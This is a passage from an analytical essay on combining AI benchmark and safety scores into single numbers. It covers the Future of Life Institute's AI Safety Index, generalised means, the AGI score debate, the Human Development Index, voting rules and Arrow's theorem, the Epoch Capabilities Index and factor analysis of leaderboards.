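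The amount of evidence about each company also varies. xAI answered the institute's survey in winter 2025 but not in summer 2026, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. Meta answered only in summer 2026 and rose from sixth to fourth. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and reviewers use the answers to score several others. Some changes in rank may therefore reflect what companies told the institute rather than how they handle risk. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

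The index covers nine companies, up from seven in summer 2025. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so adding companies doesn't mechanically change the others' scores, as it could under min-max scaling. It can still make the comparison less even. Mistral, the newest entrant and lowest scorer, objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral also didn't answer the survey, so its F may combine weak safeguards, missing information and a poor fit between the method and its business.

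### Does it help to publish the domain grades?

One defense of the index is that it hides very little. The Future of Life Institute prints all six domain grades directly below the overall grade in both the full report and a two-page summary, and the full report adds the reviewers' reasons. Anyone who reads the scorecard can see Anthropic's D+. This is a good answer to the complaint that a total hides uneven profiles.

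The scorecard is less useful for trends, because it compares the current edition with the previous one only for the overall grade. Anthropic therefore appears unchanged, and a reader has to open the winter edition to find its drop in risk assessment. The arrows that mark a changed grade can also mislead. OpenAI gets a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points because it fell from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and gets no arrow. Putting arrows beside the domain grades and basing them on unrounded scores would fix both problems.

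Many people will only see the index through the news, where journalists have led with specific risks instead of the total. In December, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) based its headline on the existential safety grades and gave the overall grades further down. The Independent opened its report on the same edition with the industry's failure to manage catastrophic risks.

Coverage of the summer 2026 edition relied more on the overall grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) opened with the top three companies' totals to two decimal places, though it warned that they don't certify how safely a model performs. Axios led with the weakened pledges, which no grade shows, and then gave the overall grades. An AFP story, published as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, reported both Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure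 on existential threats. Axios and AFP both called existential safety a serious weakness, but the only grade either gave for Anthropic was its overall C+.

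## Can a better formula than a weighted sum solve the problem?

The AI Safety Index takes a plain average, so Anthropic's scores in the other five domains made up for its D+ in existential safety. An index builder who objects to this can keep the single number. Some formulas limit how far a high score can make up for a low one, and voting rules rank systems without adding their scores.

### Generalised means

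The *generalised mean* is a family of averages with one adjustable setting, the exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $z_i$ is a system's normalised score on dimension $i$, and $n$ is the number of dimensions. The formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean when $p = 1$, and lower exponents give low scores more influence. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals $1/z_i$. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, regardless of the others.

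| System | Capability | Safety | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 52 | 45 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 52 | 45 | 30 |

All three alternatives rank the balanced system B first, which is what their supporters want. But they still give A and C the same score, although a capable system with poor safeguards raises very different concerns from a weak system with good ones.

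The alternatives also imply exchange rates, but these vary with a system's scores. For small changes and equal weights, making up for one lost point of capability takes $(s/c)^{1-p}$ points of safety, where $c$ and $s$ are the system's capability and safety scores. Under the geometric mean, that is a third of a point for A, one point for B and three points for C. Under the minimum, A could lose 60 points of capability without changing its total, but no gain in safety could make up for C losing any capability.

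The geometric mean is also sensitive to where a scale starts. Suppose another invented system, E, scores 50 on both dimensions, so A leads it by 52 to 50. If the builder then decides that 20 is the lowest meaningful safety score and subtracts 20 from both systems' safety scores, E leads by 39 to 30. The arithmetic mean would fall by 10 for each system, leaving their order unchanged. However, the geometric mean has the advantage that doubling every system's safety score never changes its ranking, while this can change an arithmetic ranking. Min-max scaling works badly with the geometric mean because it gives the worst system on each dimension a zero, which makes that system's geometric mean zero regardless of its other scores.

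### The AGI score

The best-known dispute over these formulas in AI concerns a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data. Each domain counts for a tenth of the AGI score. The table gives the two models' scores in each domain as percentages of the maximum.

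| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| AGI score (average) | 27 | 57 |

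GPT-5 scores 58% in another version of the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could be misleading, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, also proposes changing the formula. He calculates $M_p$ for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results, so no single exponent decides the outcome. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with 27% and 58% on the averages he starts from. He argues that mental abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, for instance), so a system that fails completely in one domain isn't general, however well it does elsewhere.

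Whether one ability can replace another is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Fourati cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. That finding describes differences between people and doesn't show what happens when a machine has one ability but lacks another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, and reduce its factual errors by connecting it to a search tool. They regard these as inefficient workarounds and argue that long inputs fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, strengths can partly make up for weaknesses, to a degree that depends on the task.

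Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58% (two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%). This is weak support, because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard its questions are. The later GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 94% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, so one could find a benchmark to match almost any total.

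### How much depends on one constant

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a zero for long-term memory storage, which would make their geometric means zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any lower score with a small floor, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. His reported results fit a floor of one millionth of the full domain score. For the GPT-5 scores in the table, the geometric mean in per cent is then

$$61 \times \varepsilon^{0.1}$$

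so each tenfold increase in the floor raises the result by about 26%. The choice of floor matters even more for GPT-4, which has four zeros.

| Floor, as % of the full domain score | GPT-4 geometric mean | GPT-5 geometric mean | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (Fourati) | 0.2 | 15 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 31 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 39 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 18 | 45 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 23 | 49 | 2.1 |

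(Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5 because he starts from the 58% version.) Depending on the floor, GPT-5's score is either twice GPT-4's or 66 times as high. The floor also affects his average over exponents. GPT-5's 24% becomes about 36% with a floor of 1% and about 48% with a floor of 10%.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence that the tests can detect. By that definition, a floor of one millionth is far too small. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole percentage points of the total, and each domain is worth ten points, so the lowest score above zero is 10% of a domain. A model that scores zero in a domain could still have an ability of several per cent, so a floor of 1% or 5% would be easier to defend.

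The order of the two models doesn't depend on the floor, because GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains. But the floor affects the apparent rate of progress, which matters more to a forecaster. Fourati simulates a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for long-term memory storage, and he concludes that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains. Under the geometric mean, the score rises from 15% to 54% with his floor but only from 39% to 54% with a floor of 1%, so most of the jump comes from his choice of floor.

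The domain scores are averages of narrower tests, and Fourati recalculates them too. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and zero for culture. Its average for general knowledge is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6.3%. The formula seems too harsh here, since a model with full marks in four of the five subjects clearly has more than 6.3% of an educated adult's general knowledge. Fourati instead takes such drops as signs that the averages are inflated. The builder must also decide at which level to apply a strict formula, because the zero would have lowered the result far less if culture had been one question within history.

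This trouble with floors doesn't arise if every score is above zero. Fourati's second test uses 17 benchmarks on which all four models, released in 2025, scored at least 0.5%. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest geometric mean, 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%. Lower in the ranking, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% to 57%) but a lower geometric mean (40% to 42%), because it scored only 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of how well models understand computer screens, while Claude scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would be ahead of Claude on both means. The ScreenSpot-Pro result should matter a lot to someone who wants a model to operate a computer, but probably not to someone who wants help with mathematics.

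These scores are now out of date, and newer ones for the ten domains are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the ten domains, but groups them into two broader components and leaves vision and hearing out of both. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI had suggested that AGI had arrived. It found no generally accepted test of AGI and noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. Missing results are a particular problem for the stricter formulas, because the untested ability may be the one that determines the total.

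### The Human Development Index changes its formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) originally calculated its Human Development Index as an arithmetic mean of scores for health, education and income. Critics objected from the beginning that this made the three perfect substitutes. A country could make up for any fall in its health score with an equal rise in its income score, however poor its health already was. In 2010 the UNDP switched to a geometric mean.

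Francisco Rodríguez of the UNDP defended the new index by arguing that it allows only imperfect substitution. According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez also called the trade-offs between longevity and money irrelevant to the index and said it was "incorrect" to calculate them.

Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw, but he didn't agree that the new formula was a good fix. He pointed out that how far one component can substitute for another is a question about trade-offs, so Rodríguez couldn't object to the old formula's trade-offs and call the new formula's irrelevant.

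The new formula is part of why the index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at only about 50 cents. A geometric mean makes the exchange rate depend on the ratio of the scores. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so a tiny gain in income was proportionally large and could offset a substantial loss of health. The same would happen in an AI index. A system with 1 for capability and 90 for safety has the same geometric mean as one with 2 and 45, so one more point of capability would make up for losing half of the safety score. A builder who chose the formula to protect safety probably wouldn't expect that.

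Ravallion also found that the switch alone, with the data held fixed, considerably lowered the scores of countries with low human development, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. He would have preferred an index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging. It ranks countries as a generalised mean with the same exponent would, so it penalises imbalance more gently than a geometric mean does, but someone still has to choose the exponent.

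### Ranking by votes

Every mean requires scores on a common scale, but voting rules need only the order of the systems on each benchmark. A builder can treat each benchmark as a voter and its ranking as the ballot, even if one benchmark reports accuracy in per cent and another reports speed in seconds. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers many rules for counting such ballots.

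*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) collects eight voting rules. The plurality rule counts only first places. The Borda rule gives the last system on each benchmark zero points, the next one up one point, and so on. The Copeland rule compares the systems in pairs and subtracts each system's losses from its wins. Rofin and colleagues applied five of the rules to SuperGLUE, an older set of language tests, and three produced a different winner from the arithmetic mean. On its predecessor GLUE, all five produced the same winner as the mean, but some moved the human baseline up by as many as 13 places, since people had the best results on several tasks.

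They also built each leaderboard one system at a time and counted how often adding a system changed the order of two already there. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, this happened about 8 times per run under Borda, 5 under plurality and 3 under Copeland. It never happened under the arithmetic or geometric mean of the raw scores. But some of the more stable voting rules left many systems tied. Plurality had 25 tied systems on GLUE, while Borda had none.

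Voting rules also ignore the size of a lead. If A's capability fell from 90 to 61, it would still rank above B's 60, and no ballot would change. Capability ranks the three A, B, C and safety ranks them C, B, A, so with only these two dimensions they tie under most voting rules.

### Arrow's theorem with benchmarks as voters

It is natural to hope for a voting rule without these faults. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none exists if the rule has to meet a few modest conditions. For at least three systems and at least two benchmarks, no rule that works only from rankings can do all of the following:

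- accept every possible combination of benchmark rankings and always return a consistent overall ranking
- put one system above another whenever all the benchmarks do
- decide the order of two systems only from how the benchmarks rank those two, whatever other systems are in the group
- avoid letting a single benchmark decide every comparison

Simple majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a coding benchmark ranks three systems X, Y, Z, a science benchmark ranks them Y, Z, X, and a refusal benchmark ranks them Z, X, Y. X beats Y on two of the three benchmarks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no overall ranking agrees with all three majority results.

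*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports real cycles in published test results. It uses the MMLU results from HELM. HELM is a set of evaluations that records several measures for each model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On formal logic, the three measures ranked three older models as follows.

| Place | Accuracy | Answer time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
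| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two measures to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The Borda rule avoids cycles but violates the condition that the order of two systems should not depend on other systems. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2 moved Claude to fifth and GPT-3.5 to fourth. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

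Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averages of scores on a fixed scale, because they use the sizes of the differences as well as the rankings. The order of two systems then depends only on their own scores, but the builder has to claim that points on different benchmarks are comparable. If the scale depends on which systems are being compared, as in min-max normalisation, adding a system can reverse an averaged ranking too.

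According to Gordienko and colleagues, Zhang and Hardt used the theorem in 2024 to show that benchmarks with many tasks face a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the tasks disagree about which systems are better, the more easily an irrelevant change, such as adding a system, can alter the overall ranking. Yet some disagreement is useful, because tasks that always agreed would add little to one another.

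### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. Real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues test three conditions under which majority voting meets all of Arrow's other requirements. The first two conditions need an odd number of measures.

- *Single-peaked* rankings fit one common line-up of the systems, for example from small to large. Each measure has a favorite somewhere on the line and likes systems less the further they are from it in either direction. With three systems, this means that at least one of them never comes last.
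- *Group-separable* rankings let the builder split any set of systems into two groups so that each measure places one group entirely above the other. The measures may disagree about which group is better.
- Rankings *restricted to distance 1* are nearly identical, with any two measures disagreeing about at most one pair of systems.

Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, mostly with small groups of models. For 46.5% of the combinations, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects. The conditions guarantee a consistent ranking but are not required for one, and majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of individual cases, against 66.64% for random rankings. Cycles are therefore uncommon in any given small comparison, though they are easy to find somewhere in a large leaderboard.

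The result depends heavily on which measures vote. The next table covers all cases with three measures.

| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy measures all check whether the answer matches the correct one, and differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting they tolerate. Their agreement is unsurprising, and a builder could have used any one of them alone. The conditions hold much less often when the measures cover different things, which is when people most want help combining them. Still, the majority ranking is consistent in four cases out of five, which is better than one might expect from Arrow's theorem.

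If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a single system that beats every other one and, if none exists, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results, majority voting gave a full ranking for 40, only an overall winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19. Users then choose from the shortlist according to their priorities. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) goes further and leaves two training algorithms unranked whenever one is better on performance and the other on speed.

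### Matching the rule to the use

A formula is easiest to defend when it follows from how the abilities combine in practice. Suppose a company gives an AI system many separate jobs that each need only one ability. If the scores are success rates and each weight is the share of jobs that need that ability, the weighted arithmetic mean equals the share of jobs the system should get right. Setting the weights still takes judgment, because someone has to forecast the mix of jobs.

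If every job needs all the abilities in sequence and the steps fail independently, a system's chance of success is the product of its success rates on each step. This product ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean. A system with success rates of 90% and 30% on two steps would complete 27% of its jobs, while one with 60% on both would complete 36%. To use this formula, the builder has to judge whether the steps are independent and whether people can work around a weak one.

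The minimum suits cases in which the weakest part limits the whole system and no other part can replace it. But to identify the weakest part, the builder must know whether 30 on one scale is worse than 40 on another. Voting avoids that comparison, so it is useful when nobody can defend a common scale. The builder must still decide what gets a vote. If each benchmark gets one, nine coding benchmarks that agree will always outvote one safety benchmark. Rofin and colleagues offer a version that gives each group of tasks the same total weight, though someone must still define the groups.

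Capability and safety don't fit any of these cases well. A model's tendency to help with dangerous requests isn't a failed step in a job, and the people it endangers may not be the ones who benefit from its capability. Anyone who combines the two into one score still has to decide how much extra risk a more useful system is worth, and that decision is harder to see in an exponent than in a weight.

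## When is one number a good summary of AI capability?

A single score makes most sense within one dimension, such as capability. Models that do well on coding tests usually do well on mathematics and science tests too. If one underlying ability explains this, an average of many tests should estimate that ability better than most single tests do, and nobody has to decide how much mathematical skill makes up for weaker coding.

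### Effects of one trait, or parts of a whole?

Indicators can be *reflective* or *formative*. Reflective indicators are effects of one underlying trait. For example, the temperature of a room determines the readings of five thermometers in it, so removing one thermometer makes the estimate only slightly less precise. Formative indicators are separate parts that together define the concept. Rent, food and transport make up a household's spending in this way, so leaving out rent changes what the total measures.

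Averaging helps with thermometers because their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of $k$ benchmark scores equals a model's true ability plus an error, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of $d$ points. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If twelve tests are each off by about 6 points and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 1.7 points. But errors the tests share don't cancel. If a developer trains a model on questions resembling those in all twelve tests, every score will be too high, and so will the average.

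With formative indicators, a low score may be accurate rather than an error. The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is formative, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage reflected a missing ability rather than a chance error in measuring a general ability that the other nine domains measured more accurately.

Correlations alone can't settle which case applies. Effects of one trait must correlate, but unrelated things can too. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, yet nobody would average the two. Coding and mathematics scores might likewise rise together because developers improve their training in both with each new generation of models.

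### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmarks as reflective. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. A plain average of whatever scores exist would favor models that had taken only easy tests. Exam boards face the same problem when students sit different papers, and one solution is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. Ho and colleagues use a formula of this kind:

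$$\text{score}(m,b) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

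| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steeper benchmark separates models near its own difficulty well, but it soon becomes too easy or too hard for everyone else.

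To fit the formula, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are close to the actual ones. This is possible because the benchmarks have models in common. If the models that do best elsewhere get only 10% on a benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a high difficulty. A new model that gets 40% on it then receives a high capability estimate, even if nobody has tested the model on the easier benchmarks.

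The fit determines only relative positions, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it has no human baseline and no value that corresponds to AGI. Epoch AI notes that difficulty here means difficulty for AI models, and that people may find quite different tasks hard.

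Nobody sets the weights in Epoch AI's index by hand, but Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks, of which there were 41 as of June 2026. Almost none of them test cybersecurity, so the index would barely rise if a model improved only at hacking.

Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new method as a better-justified way to estimate uncertainty. The formula is the same, but the fit now produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean of that range with a 90% interval. The new method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. On ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability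 of about 178, while 99% corresponds to about 167. Including the other benchmarks reduces the effect, but it will matter more as models get perfect scores on more tests.

### A check against an outside measure

If the benchmarks reflect one ability, the index should predict results on tests that weren't used to build it. Ho and colleagues checked this against the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours. They used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the time horizon from the index, then tested the line on the rest.

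The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizon between models. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same analysis, the median was 62%. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%. SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, predicted time horizon less well than guessing the average for every model, which is surprising because time horizon is based on software tasks. Six benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath at 97%, but each of those results is based on at most 13 models, about half as many as the index had.

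Averaging noisy effects of one trait would produce roughly this result. The combination would do better than most of its components, and a few components would do better than the combination by luck or because they happen to suit the target. But time horizons and index values both rise with release date, so any steadily rising measure would correlate with time horizons to some extent. A stricter check would compare models released at about the same time.

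### What the single number leaves over

Ho and colleagues say their formula assumes one number can capture capability, "which is of course not the case." They chose it because it was the simplest version to try, and they checked where it fails by calculating the *residual*, the difference between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score the formula predicts. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average.

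Some of the variation that a single number doesn't explain follows a pattern by company. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified. Random measurement error would not push models from one company in the same direction. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths.

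Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only that domain's benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. The cybersecurity version adds 34 benchmarks that the general index doesn't use.

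Scores for a single domain can reverse an overall ranking. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it led the general index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Anyone who used the general index to choose a model for software engineering would have chosen the weaker one.

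The domain versions can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show a sudden jump or one company's models pulling ahead in a domain, but a forecaster who wants to compare long-run trends has to use the benchmarks themselves.

### One factor or several?

Residuals show that one number misses something without showing how much structure there is to miss. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, put that question to a copy of Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard from July 6, 2026, with the hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance. The data cover 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning that they imitate paid work:

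- GDPval, which ranks models by comparing their output on professional tasks in pairs
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of tasks on a computer's command line
- τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools while talking to a simulated user
- τ³-Banking, a later test from the same family, set in a bank

Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results rest on those 96.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. A variable that explains much of what the scores share is called a *general factor*. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first explained 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Zhu reports that Ryan Kearns (2026) had found something similar on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of models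 with downloadable weights. A single factor there explained 72% of the shared variance and tracked the models' size.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models any more, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Abilities with nothing else in common would still correlate if they all improved over time, so Zhu removed the linear time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. When Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

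Much of the agreement seems to remain after the correction. The correction may also remove too much, since newer models are more capable and part of that improvement could be general. On balance, these results suggest that a general factor exists, but comparing models from different years makes it look stronger than it is.

#### Zhu's structural test

Zhu then tested whether the four economic benchmarks form a separate factor. The test was parallel analysis, which compares each factor with what random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. In the unadjusted scores, the first factor accounts for as much variation as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks would on their own, compared with 1.8 in random data. The second accounts for 0.9, which is below the 1.6 that random data can produce. Only one factor passes, both before and after the adjustment for release date, so by this test there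 is no separate economic factor.

If one extracts three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks load on the same one. But that factor isn't purely economic, because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loads on it more strongly than either τ benchmark.

#### Zhu's predictive test

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors extracted from them. With ridge regression, a linear method that guards against fitting noise, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%.

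The mean squared error fell from about 0.225 to 0.188, in units where each benchmark has a variance of 1. This gain of 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) removes about a sixth of the error that the average leaves. The gain was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain on τ²-Bench. The overall gain was almost the same (0.038) when Zhu kept just one configuration of each model.

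The result depends heavily on the prediction method.

| Method | Type | Gain from using three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | linear | +0.037 |
| Elastic net | linear | +0.036 |
| Gradient boosting | tree-based | −0.18 |
| Random forest | tree-based | −0.23 |

Tree-based methods repeatedly split the data into groups, and 96 cases leave few in each group. They also predicted worse than ridge regression when given only the average, so the linear results deserve more weight. Still, the linear gain was small and became a large loss with tree-based methods, which makes it only modest evidence for extra structure.

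The extra structure also isn't specific to the economic benchmarks. Under ridge regression, using three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by 0.048 on average, slightly more than it improved predictions of the economic ones.

#### How both tests can be right

Suppose two models have the same average score, but one is better at long tasks with tools and the other at exam questions. The average predicts the same GDPval result for both. Predictions that also use their separate scores can put the first model higher, and will be slightly more accurate across many such pairs. This is true even if these differences in strengths are tiny compared with the gap between a model from 2024 and one from 2026.

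The structural test has a much higher threshold. With 96 configurations, a second factor would have had to explain about 13% of the total variation, the equivalent of about 1.6 benchmarks, to stand out from chance. The one Zhu found explains about 8%, which is too little to establish a separate ability but can be enough to improve a prediction. The threshold would fall with more models, so "no separate economic factor" means that Zhu did not detect one in these data.

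The number of factors found depends on the models, the benchmarks and the rule for how many factors to keep. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026), using a more lenient rule, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number of factors is therefore a poor guide to whether a single score is good enough. It is more useful to know how much accuracy a single score loses for a particular purpose. For predicting one benchmark from others, Zhu puts the loss at a few percentage points of explained variation.

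### Using one capability number in a forecast

A general index works best for broad questions about models that differ a lot. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how outdated the models in academic studies of AI are. The studies cover medicine, law, education and other fields, and no single benchmark covers all the models involved, so Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the difference of about 8 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart. Most papers don't say when the tests took place, so many of the dates are estimates. The 746 papers that do say were still behind, but by a median of only 3.52 points.

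A general index also gives forecasters a long series to extend. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Based on data from September 1, 2026, the trend pointed to about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. The projection used the older fitting method, so some of the difference may come from the change in method.

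Even a long series can give a bad forecast if the pace of progress changes. Models without reasoning had gained only about 6 points a year, and extending their trend to November 2026 would have given about 146, which is 28 points too low.

A forecast in index points is also useful only if readers know what the points mean. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Ho and colleagues used a conversion of this kind to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Because the conversion is exponential, a moderate uncertainty in points becomes about a twelvefold range in the time horizon.

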